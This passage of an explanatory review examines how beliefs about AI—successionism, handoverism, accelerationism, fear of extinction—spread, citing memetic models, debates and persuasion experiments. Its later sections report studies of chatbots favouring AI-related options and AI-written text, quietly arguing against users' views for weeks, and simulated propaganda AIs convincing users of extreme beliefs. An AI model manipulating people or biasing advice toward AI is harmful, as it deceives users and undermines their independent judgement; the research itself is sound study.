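| Content bias | Growth from any starting share, in every community | The belief thrives in one group and dies in a very similar one |
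| Conformity | A threshold share, after which the belief sustains itself | Steady growth from a tiny share with no outside help |
| Prestige bias | Spread depends on the standing of the holders, even in unrelated fields | Famous converts make no difference |
| Cultural attraction | People who have not met change the idea in the same way | The idea survives many retellings unchanged, or changes at random |
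| Epidemic | Talk peaks and declines without any refutation | Talk stays at a steady high level for years |
| Complex contagion | The same number of holders spread it further in a clustered network | One contact persuades people as well as several do |
| Informational cascade | Large crowds reverse after small public news | People stick to the choice after strong contrary news |

More than one model can accurately describe how the same belief spreads. For example, a belief could spread by complex contagion within a research community, reach investors through a prestigious person who has adopted it, and then set off a cascade among those investors.

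Nobody appears to have measured the main quantities in these models for any belief about AI. These quantities include the appeal of a belief's content (B), the strength of conformity (D), the advantage a belief gains from prestigious holders (P) and the length of a round. They also include the rates at which people pass on AI stories and lose interest in them, the number of contacts a person needs before adopting accelerationism or a fear of extinction, and how often people misunderstand these beliefs when they hear them.

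Opinion polls measure p for whole countries, but to estimate D, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and know what each person's contacts believed before that person changed their mind. Timing also matters, because when half the population holds a belief, the conformity term in the equation is zero and the belief grows at the same rate whether D is large or small. Researchers who began surveying at that stage could not tell whether the belief ever had a threshold to cross.

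## Memetic explanations of AI ideologies and the question of truth

Jan Kulveit, who wrote about the Xhosa prophecy, has also tried to predict which beliefs about AI will spread. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, he argues that successionism will attract people because it relieves a kind of mental pain. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he tries to explain its spread without relying on that judgment. His argument has four steps:

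1. AI progress creates painful tensions in people's minds.
2. Ideas that relieve a widespread tension tend to spread, whether or not they are true.
3. Existing ideas supply the material for an ideology that would relieve these tensions.
4. Ideologies that welcome replacement by AI will therefore appear and spread. The pressure is strongest when human-level AI seems near, and among people close to those who are building it.

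He lists five tensions. First, most people who build AI know the argument that it could end in disaster and are speeding it up anyway, which conflicts with almost everyone's wish to be the hero of their own story. Second, a world in which machines outdo people at everything is sad to imagine, even if nobody dies. Third, extinction is dreadful to think about. Fourth, people want to be on the winning side. Fifth, people have learned from centuries of experience that technology improves life, which clashes with the warnings about AI. The belief that AI is humanity's worthy heir would relieve all five.

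### Whether the tension exists

Kulveit has no survey of how AI workers feel, but Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) gives some support for his description. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, writes that people there constantly discuss the probability of human extinction, and that many put it at 10% or higher.

Some readers of Kulveit's post doubted that successionists feel this tension. One suggested that most successionists never seriously consider the downsides because they assume that progress is good. Kulveit counts that assumption as a source of the tension, but this reader thinks it prevents the tension. Either could be true of a particular person, and only asking people would show which is more common.

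Another reader asked whether anyone has a tension to resolve except the few people who both work in AI and accept that it is dangerous. Kulveit answered that this is only one of the five tensions, and that together they probably affect more than a minority of the population. But a schoolteacher can dread extinction or obsolescence as much as an engineer can, so the more these other tensions matter, the less reason there is to expect successionism to cluster around AI companies, which is the last step of his argument.

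### What relief can explain

Kulveit bases the second step on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly makes predictions and tries to reduce its errors. Contradictions between a person's own models of the world also produce error, so people welcome ideas that reconcile them. The argument does not depend on this theory. Psychologists have studied the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, called cognitive dissonance, since the 1950s.

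In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the task more highly than those who got $20, supposedly because they had no good excuse for the lie and so came to believe it. By that logic, the very high salaries at AI companies should reduce the need for a comforting ideology, since engineers can justify their work by the pay.

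Even if people do look for relief, successionism is only one of the beliefs that can provide it. Kulveit mentions more popular justifications, such as "the risk is not that high" and the idea that it is better for the good guys to build AI first. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes a plan of the second kind that the writer Scott Alexander wants to keep available. Under this plan, the companies that care most about safety build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last possible moment before their rivals. Buterin attributes the appeal of such plans to a change in the Bay Area's AI scene, which he thinks now favors small coalitions over large ones. His explanation is about whom people want to cooperate with and doesn't assume that anyone is in pain.

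Relief also has to outweigh a belief's disadvantages. In the equation for content bias and conformity, relief raises B, the appeal of the belief's content, and the repugnance most people feel at human extinction lowers it. Suppose repugnance lowers B by 0.1 for everyone, relief raises it by 0.15 for people who build AI, and the strength of conformity, D, is 0.2. B is then 0.05 among builders and −0.1 among everyone else. Successionism would therefore die out among builders, despite the relief it gives them, unless more than 37.5% of them already held it. Among everyone else, the threshold is 75%.

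These numbers are invented, but they show that a belief can relieve real tension and still fail to spread. Kulveit is too confident in writing that some ideology will fill the gap and the only question is which one.

### The raw materials

The third step is the easiest to support. Kulveit argues that successionism draws on contempt for humanity, including guilt over what people have done to animals and the environment. Its supporters can borrow from campaigns against racism and animal cruelty to describe loyalty to humans as prejudice. Moravec's term "mind children" presents AI as humanity's offspring, and theories of history present its victory as inevitable. Kulveit also finds an older admiration for power and speed in Andreessen's manifesto, which adapts a passage by the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, a co-author of the Fascist Manifesto.

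The Andreessen example is poor, because in the passage Kulveit quotes, Andreessen declares that people are "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", which is close to the opposite of successionism. A culture this large also contains material for almost any ideology. For example, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, recently used the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and not to robots. The supply of old ideas therefore makes successionism possible without making it more likely than its rivals.

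### Whether successionism is spreading near AI companies

Some prominent technologists, including Moravec, held successionist beliefs well before human-level AI seemed close. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Google's co-founder Larry Page considers superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly called efforts to protect human consciousness "sentimental nonsense". Teslo writes that Elon Musk first took an interest in AI to oppose Page's successionism, which would date Page's view to at least a decade ago. Kulveit's prediction is about how the belief grows, so early believers do not refute it, but they suggest that the belief can arise without much pressure.

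There is little evidence that more people are coming to accept the replacement of humanity. Teslo has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but she thinks this view is uncommon. The AI researcher David Krueger, whom Kulveit thanks for comments on the post, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI builders are driven by the desire for money and the fear that somebody else will build it anyway, and that some also want AI to replace humanity, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

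Dan Hendrycks gives a different explanation in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He argues that many people in AI development lean toward utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and that they could therefore prefer a universe full of blissful AIs to one with humans in it. On this account, they accept succession because it follows from values they already had.

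Teslo encountered a milder view much more often. An employee of a large AI company told her that a benevolent AI would eventually rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. "Handoverism" is a name for the view that humanity should entrust its future to AI in this way.

He sounds resigned, not heroic. One of Kulveit's readers had predicted something like this by comparing AI with death. People cope with death by accepting it, avoiding the subject or finding it meaningful, and the reader expected acceptance to be the most common response to AI too. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes the same mood in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He says people in the industry share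 this expectation because they feel it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. Ball detests the idea and thinks its adherents have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people.

### The dispute over handing authority to AI

In November 2026, the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which cites people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They described a consensus among "some employees" that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases it should. Supporters of this handover compare it with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also mentions a company slide from several years earlier that described a "utopia ruled by god in a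 box".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks that letting it drive cars or design cancer drugs is often desirable and would save many lives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control to improve their commercial and political position.

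Commentators disagreed about the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements and doubts that the slide had full company approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. In February he said that society would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, but he has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if AI would make them better.

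The report only weakly supports Kulveit. A consensus among some employees could mean ten people or a thousand, and Lotz (2026) repeated the phrase five days later in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also without a number. Nobody had counted such employees before, so the report cannot show that the view has spread. People who expect AI to take good care of humanity are also not successionists, since they want humanity to survive. And the employees may hold their view because they find the comparison with self-driving cars convincing.

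Amodei's denial is weak evidence against Kulveit, because it is one executive's statement of his own beliefs, not his staff's. Everyone involved also had commercial reasons to speak as they did. Anthropic had held its initial public offering the week before, and some AI leaders privately feared that talk of handing over decisions would feed a public backlash. Mowshowitz thinks the "top AI executives" who criticized Anthropic were largely repeating a line from OpenAI, its competitor.

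Williams also cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but this is one observer's impression.

### Explaining the fear of AI

Critics have long offered similar explanations for the belief that AI could end humanity. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci compares writing about AI with early Christian hopes for the apocalypse, in which God ends history and gives the righteous new bodies in a perfect world. In the AI version, evolution or technological progress takes God's place. The comparison fits hope at least as well as fear, since Geraci's main examples include Moravec and Kurzweil. The anthropologist Beth Singler found hope at a transhumanist conference in Britain, where a speaker wanted technology to phase out suffering, and despair on LessWrong. She interprets both as forms of anxiety.

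These comparisons may explain where people got the story's structure, but they don't help much in judging whether AI is dangerous. Forecasts of nuclear war also describe the end of the world, and they concern weapons that exist.

Status anxiety may also explain some beliefs about AI. People who have built their careers on being clever have the most status to lose to a cleverer machine, so they may find one especially threatening. But someone who admires intelligence above everything could just as easily take pride in creating a superior mind, as Moravec did. Concern for status could lead the same person to fear AI or welcome it, and this explanation does not predict which.

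One of Kulveit's readers attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen the suggestion that AI risk appeals to people partly because they feel they have secret knowledge with very high stakes. The reader thinks this is true of some people but is not the main reason most thoughtful people are interested. Heads of AI companies now discuss the risk in public, so if secrecy were the main reason, interest should have faded.

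Certainty of doom may even be comfortable. Another reader, unsure whether this applied to them, pointed out that someone who already expects the worst is hurt less by further bad news and can try to help without feeling that the fate of the universe depends on them.

### Explaining the wish to go faster

People usually explain accelerationism as self-interest. Venture capitalists and AI companies make more money if nobody slows them down, so Andreessen's objection to delay is unsurprising. Accelerationists may say what is good for business without believing it, or they may believe it sincerely, partly because they would hate to find out that it was false. Only the second possibility explains why people hold the belief, though the first may explain much of its promotion.

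Self-interest explains the spread of accelerationism better than it explains its origin, because the e/acc movement began six months before the release of ChatGPT and well before most of the investment boom. Self-interest also does not explain why the movement invokes the will of the universe. Kulveit's theory can, because a cosmic purpose makes an engineer's work feel heroic in a way that profit does not. The two explanations are compatible, and money may determine which comforting ideas reach many people.

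### When the origin of a belief counts against it

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence about a molecule, but he was right that benzene has a ring structure.

The origin of a belief matters when it leaves a person with no reason to hold that belief. Suppose an engineer is sure that a rival company will release a new model in March, and then remembers that she read the date in a novel. Philosophers call the argument against her belief a debunking argument. Its two premises are that a certain process explains her belief, and that this process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. The date could still be right, so she should go back to not knowing rather than conclude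 that the release will not be in March.

The same reasoning shows how much evidence other people's beliefs provide. Suppose 30% of AI builders would become successionists even if successionism were false, because it is comforting, and 40% would if it were true, because good arguments would persuade some more of them. Learning that a particular builder is a successionist should then raise an undecided person's confidence in successionism from 50% to about 57%. If comfort alone explained the belief, both figures would be 30%, and learning this should not raise the person's confidence.

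To debunk successionism, Kulveit therefore has to show that good reasoning contributes little to it. He argues in the comments that because questions about ultimate value are so hard, people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and those without much philosophical discipline choose the reasons that suit them. He adds that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he has in mind, and that competent ones who look at the arguments find clear mistakes.

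This is plausible, but the only way to check it is to look at the arguments. One reader, who says he does not work in AI and so lacks the temptations Kulveit describes, argues that if people are likely to find another way to destroy themselves anyway, powerful AI may be the best chance that any intelligence survives in the solar system. His premise may be wrong, and it does not show why intelligence without people would be worth having. Both objections concern the argument itself, so the comfort it might give an engineer is irrelevant to them.

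Another reader worried that explanations like Kulveit's would discredit nearly all beliefs. They would if relief from tension explained nearly all beliefs, but Kulveit says many ideas, such as the rule that people should stop at a red light, spread because they are accurate or useful.

### The same causes for every belief

In the 1970s the sociologist David Bloor proposed that researchers should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Otherwise they tend to credit their own side's beliefs to evidence and their opponents' to psychology. Applied to beliefs about AI, the rule gives something like this:

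| Belief | Comfort it offers | Who gains from it | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successionism | Builders are heroes and the future is good | People who want to build AI without limits | Moravec held it when human-level AI seemed decades away |
| Accelerationism | Progress will keep improving life | Investors and AI companies | e/acc began before ChatGPT |
| AI may end humanity | Special knowledge and a part in saving the world | Safety researchers, who gain funding and influence | The belief is frightening |
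| Talk of extinction hides present harms | The frightening forecasts do not need attention | Researchers who study present harms | The harms they cite exist whatever their motives |

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected under Kulveit's post that a plausible story can be told about how any belief spreads, so the existence of such a story can't count against a particular belief. Ngo agrees that memetic forces are powerful and underrated, but he wrote that someone could write a very similar post about AI safety. He called Kulveit's method a new weapon that one side had developed against the other, and said it was bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three separate posts: a neutral account of how ideologies spread, a rebuttal of successionism, and only then an explanation of its appeal. Another reader complained that almost everyone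 interested in memetics wants "a Scientific Reason Why My Opponents Are Wrong" and has little use for experiments.

Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about the spread of belief in doom and has notes for a post about it, but that other writers had already covered the subject for LessWrong's readers. He said people do not see the point of an abstract account without an example, and any example would have been controversial. He accepted that he could have used several examples.

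He also remarked that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of which ideology it is. If so, readers can't judge whether successionism is false from the fact that his post makes it less attractive. His advice to be suspicious of any neat answer that makes you the hero doesn't help them judge either, since people who work to prevent extinction can also see themselves as heroes.

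### What would test the account

Almost any outcome fits Kulveit's account as it stands. Engineers can relieve their tension by becoming successionists, by deciding that the risk is low, or by deciding that their own company is the good one. To be testable, the account would have to predict who will choose successionism over the alternatives.

Researchers could interview engineers before they join AI companies and every year afterward. If Kulveit is right, those who worry most about AI and have no other justification for their work should convert to successionism most often, and those who leave the industry should lose interest in it. If Hendrycks is right, the converts should mostly have been utilitarians before they were hired. If successionists never felt fear, they should report none in their early interviews. The interviews would have to be confidential, since the dispute at Anthropic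 shows that an honest answer could be awkward for an employer.

An experiment could separate relief from the other causes more directly. Researchers could randomly assign some worried engineers to ease the tension another way, such as by spending time in nature, as Kulveit recommends, and then give all the engineers the same successionist essay. If people adopt successionism for relief, the essay should persuade fewer of the engineers who have already found relief.

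## Experiments on how messages about AI and risk are passed on and change minds

Nobody has run that experiment on AI engineers. Researchers have studied how warnings change as people repeat them, but none of those warnings were about AI. They have also studied how much a single message about AI changes readers' opinions and, more recently, chatbots as another way ideas reach people.

### Passing a warning along

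In a transmission chain, one person learns something and tells a second, who tells a third, and so on. Researchers record each version and compare them.

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, had 15 chains of about ten people each pass on information about triclosan, a widely used antibacterial chemical whose safety is in dispute. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles with different views of it, then discussed it face to face with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to the third, and so on.

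Most of the facts were lost along the way. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and only three reached the last, all distorted. The messages in different chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's first message was missing from another's, and by the tenth message the share was 87%. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

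The tone lasted better than the facts. Both reassuring and alarming statements became rarer, but the reassuring ones did so faster. According to the researchers' fitted curves, the tenth speaker made about 11% as many reassuring statements as the first, and about 24% as many alarming ones. People in different chains changed the tone in roughly the same way, as Sperber's theory of attraction predicts, but they changed the details in different ways.

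People may have kept the bad news because bad news is generally more interesting to repeat. But these participants were also fairly worried about chemicals before they began, averaging about 0.65 on a scale from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous). More worried people tended to drop the reassuring statements, and less worried people tended to do the opposite. The correlation was only 0.25. The researchers also calculated it using the worry people reported after the conversations, so arguing that triclosan was dangerous could have made people more worried.

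Moussaïd and colleagues then simulated longer chains. In their model, a listener's worry changes as follows:

new worry = old worry + s × (negative share of the message − old worry)

The variable s is the fraction of the gap between their own view and a message that people close after hearing it, about 0.45 in the experiment. If someone's worry is 0.65 and they hear a message that is 85% negative, their worry rises by 0.45 × (0.85 − 0.65), to 0.74. Each simulated speaker then shifts the message toward their own view before passing it on. After 50 retellings among simulated people who all started with the same opinion, the message was usually strongly alarming or strongly reassuring, depending largely on that opinion. If real groups behave this way, a balanced article about AI would become frightening among people who already fear AI and encouraging among accelerationists.

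The messages became more alarming, but the experiment provides weaker evidence about participants' fear, which may not have increased. Only one participant had heard of triclosan, so the researchers used people's worry about chemicals in food and cosmetics as the "before" measurement. According to their fitted line, someone who heard a message exactly as negative as their earlier opinion later rated triclosan 0.14 lower than they had rated those chemicals.

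Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, asked whether some risks attract more negativity than others. Psychologists call dangers that are uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic "dread risks". The researchers had 154 people, with an average age of about 23, write messages to one another in chains. Seven chains were about nuclear energy, which people dread, and seven were about food additives, which they dread less. The first person in each chain read four articles that together gave a balanced account. Of the statements that took a side, 74% were negative in the nuclear chains and 65% in the food chains.

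The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food chains. Jagiello and Hills conclude that negativity grows faster for dreaded topics, but when they directly tested the difference between the two trends, it was not significant (p = 0.62). With so few chains, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

The researchers also tried to correct the messages by splitting each chain into two branches at the sixth position. In one branch, the sixth person read the original articles as well as the latest message. These people distorted 20% of the message, compared with 61% in the other branch, but were not significantly less negative. People who knew more about the topic beforehand changed their opinions less.

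In a University of Warwick press release (2018), Hills called society "an amplifier for risk". That claim is too general, because the transmission chains about food showed no clear trend, and in the triclosan simulations a calm group amplified reassurance.

Other research suggests that prior worry is only part of the explanation. In *The Sky Is Falling* (2017), Keely Bebbington and colleagues passed a story along chains of four people. Its bad events survived better than its good ones, and people tended to turn ambiguous events into bad ones. In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* (2014), Daniel Fessler, Anne Pisor and Carlos David Navarrete found in two American studies that people believed bad news more readily, especially if they thought the world was dangerous. The proposed reason is that ignoring a true warning can kill someone, whereas believing a false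 one usually leads only to needless caution. This reasoning applies better to dangers like poisonous berries than to AI, since stopping AI research over a false warning could mean a large loss.

*Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* describes a group game in which players could signal safety or danger to their neighbors while a "disaster" might or might not be coming. Safety signals spread faster than danger signals, even when the reassurance was false and the warnings were true. In a later version, described in *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false safety signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further after that, apparently because players had learned from experience. Unlike with floods, people can't learn this way about a disaster that kills everyone.

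Fear may not help a warning spread either. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reused the triclosan articles in an experiment and found that stressed participants amplified the risk less. However, stress in a laboratory is not much like years of worry about AI.

### Whether this favors warnings about AI

Warnings about AI probably spread somewhat more easily than promises in ordinary conversation. Human extinction meets every part of the definition of dread risk, and the experiments with stories suggest that people pass on bad events more easily even when nobody feared the subject beforehand. But this advantage applies to the alarming tone rather than the argument. If only three of 30 facts about a chemical remain after ten conversations, Häggström's premises and theses are unlikely to remain either, and the tenth person may hear little more than that AI is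 dangerous.

People who want faster AI can also present their case as a warning. Andreessen does this when he writes about deaths caused by delaying AI, and so does anyone who says that China will win if America hesitates. A general preference for bad news could therefore help both sides. It should do the most harm to techno-utopianism that only describes a pleasant future.

### Reading and hearing about the dangers of AI

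*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, testing the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines and opening lines about AI catastrophes, present harms, or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

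The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. The increases in the first and third experiments were 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale, about what you would get if one reader in four moved up a point. The evidence that the headlines distracted people from present harms was weak and inconsistent. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance. In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

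This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make ordinary readers care much less about present harms, but weak evidence about how headlines affect companies, funders and regulators. A reader can worry about bias and extinction at the same time, but a regulator with ten staff has to choose which problems they will work on.

A public talk also seems to have changed people's views, though the evidence is weaker. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then interviewed him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, which lasted about an hour, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies continued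 largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the before and after answers of 89 people and found that the median rose from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range, so the smallest possible rise in the median was from 50% to 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. After the event, 29 people chose a higher range, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

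The event probably did affect people's answers, since careless answering alone would have moved about as many down as up. Without a control group, however, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from social pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-authored the study. The audience was also unusual in that 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

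Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments. The experts may also have already heard Soares's arguments and taken them into account.

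People also became more confident in their estimates, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that beliefs really changed. That may be right, but a persuasive talk can make people more confident whether or not its conclusion is true.

Written warnings can have a similar effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a side test in a larger experiment, in which 97 people read a packet of articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterward, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. Their views about AI replacing workers changed little or not at all. The results were inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI changed, which is surprising given what they had read.

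This test also had no comparison group. The questions about safety testing were different before and after the reading, which may explain some of the apparent loss of confidence. The change in views about society is more convincing, because the researchers measured it with one general question and the statistical evidence for it was very strong.

### Which messages move people

That experiment was mainly meant to test critics' common complaint that describing AI with human-like words such as "thinks" and "decides" misleads the public and feeds hype. Hou and colleagues produced two versions of articles about language models and recommendation systems. One version said, for example, that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers randomly assigned 718 people to one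 version or the other and measured 13 opinions before and after.

The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 results favored no effect and one was inconclusive. The experiment gives little support to the idea that changing the vocabulary of the debate about AI would calm it, though years of reading that machines think might have an effect that one session does not.

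The subject of a warning seems to matter more. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best overall, and those about existential risk did worst. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk somewhat higher, fourth of the six themes.

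Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilize the public, conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme, but their method cannot show that. It ranks messages against one another, so one would come last even if all 18 would persuade people to act. The study also measured which messages people find compelling, but not whether they took any action afterward. In focus groups, the researchers found that people rarely connected threats to their own jobs with political action, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. The theme that people find most compelling may therefore not be the one that mobilizes them.

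The low ranking is consistent with the results of the transmission chains. People might readily repeat a frightening claim about extinction because it is striking, but not want to write to a politician about it.

Few experiments have tested the messages people use to argue for faster AI. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early exception, a 2019 survey experiment about an arms race with China. Americans read one of three short news articles or none. One quoted a national security official who said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and it did little to change people's views. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and it reduced agreement with more military investment in AI by 27%.

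Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. The article about staying ahead therefore had little to add, so its result doesn't show that talk of a race has no effect. The result for Musk's warning is also hard to interpret, because the third article quoted Stephen Hawking on the same danger of war and had no clear effect. The difference could be due to the speaker, to Hawking's appeal to common humanity, or to chance.

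In April 2026, most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The pollster mentioned this trade-off in the question, so the result doesn't show whether mentioning China changes people's minds. To test that, the pollster would have to leave China out of the question for half of the respondents.

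There is even less evidence on optimistic messages. Hoes and Gilardi included headlines about AI's benefits, but their article focuses on the distraction question and doesn't estimate how much those headlines changed opinions. No published trial appears to have tested how people respond to the claim that advanced AI is inevitable, which Sutton and some AI employees rely on. That claim could make people give up opposing AI or alarm them into opposing it sooner.

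### Chatbots as carriers

Chatbots can also change a story when they retell it. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023), Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had an early version of ChatGPT summarize stories and then summarize its own summaries. It tended to keep the same kinds of details that people do, including negative, threatening and gossipy ones. That model is long out of date, so the result mainly shows that a model trained on human writing can acquire human biases about which details to keep.

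Some models also seem to favor AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models recommended AI-related options disproportionately often when users asked for advice. This need not be bias, since AI could have been a good choice. Their salary test is stronger evidence of bias because the models' estimates could be checked against actual pay. The models overestimated pay in AI jobs more than in similar jobs outside AI.

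In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues, including Kulveit, found that models choosing between two descriptions of the same thing chose the model-written one more often than human judges did. This preference could give ideas that people write up with AI an advantage wherever AI selects what others read, though it is not an opinion about how fast AI should develop.

None of these tests shows that chatbots change what people believe. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured this directly for views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They built their own chatbot service, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some users' views on basic income whenever the subject came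 up naturally. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects would correspond to shifts of about one and 21 percentage points.

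Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted users had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but the share reached only 60%. Even if the whole effect came from those users, each would have shifted by about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks may be less persuasive than a sustained argument. The timing also differed, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward.

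People may talk to chatbots about AI more often than about basic income, which would give a chatbot more chances to influence their views on AI. A company that wanted to promote AI could also argue for it openly. But users can leave such a conversation, whereas survey participants have agreed to take part. Warnings may also protect people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some people, chosen at random, were warned before they talked to a persuasive chatbot, and the warning helped them resist it.

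Computer simulations give much larger effects. *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) simulates a social network of humans and AIs. Each user sends messages, sees some of the others' messages and may adopt beliefs from them, more readily if those beliefs are close to the user's own. After a number of exchanges, the program revises the users' messaging strategies, favoring those that earned the most reward, for instance by attracting views.

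In a simulation by Bossens and colleagues, which involved no real people, AIs received 80% to 95% of the views when they could send messages more often, revise their strategies faster and have more influence over which messages the network recommends. AIs designed for propaganda typically convinced half of the simulated humans of an extreme belief, and up to 85% when users took their beliefs from only a few channels. The AIs succeeded largely because of the advantages the researchers gave them, so the simulation is useful for comparing platform designs but cannot predict how many real people would change their minds.

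*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) forecasts that AI will speed up cultural evolution as it produces, selects and passes on more of our ideas, and that culture may then stop serving human interests. Experiments so far support only some of the conditions for this. Models favor some kinds of content over others, and they can persuade people who agree to talk with them. Nobody has measured whether beliefs in a whole society now change faster because of AI.

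Public discussion of AI and conversations with chatbots might also reinforce each other. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) hypothesize that news and arguments about AI unsettle people's assumptions about minds and knowledge, which may make them more willing to accept what a chatbot tells them. Experimenters could test this by giving some people news about AI and others news about something else before both groups talk with a chatbot.

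### Effects the experiments miss

Most of these experiments measured opinions within an hour or so of the message. Velez and colleagues followed up later in a smaller test during the first month of their study, when they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. A chatbot that praised social media moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was 0.101, or 60% as large. An effect can therefore last for weeks, but three weeks is too short to tell whether it would last for the years that a career in AI or a campaign against it takes.

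Changes in behavior are harder to measure than changes in opinion. Hoes and Gilardi asked about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but signing a petition takes little effort. None of the experiments recorded whether anyone changed jobs, moved money or voted differently because of a message about AI.

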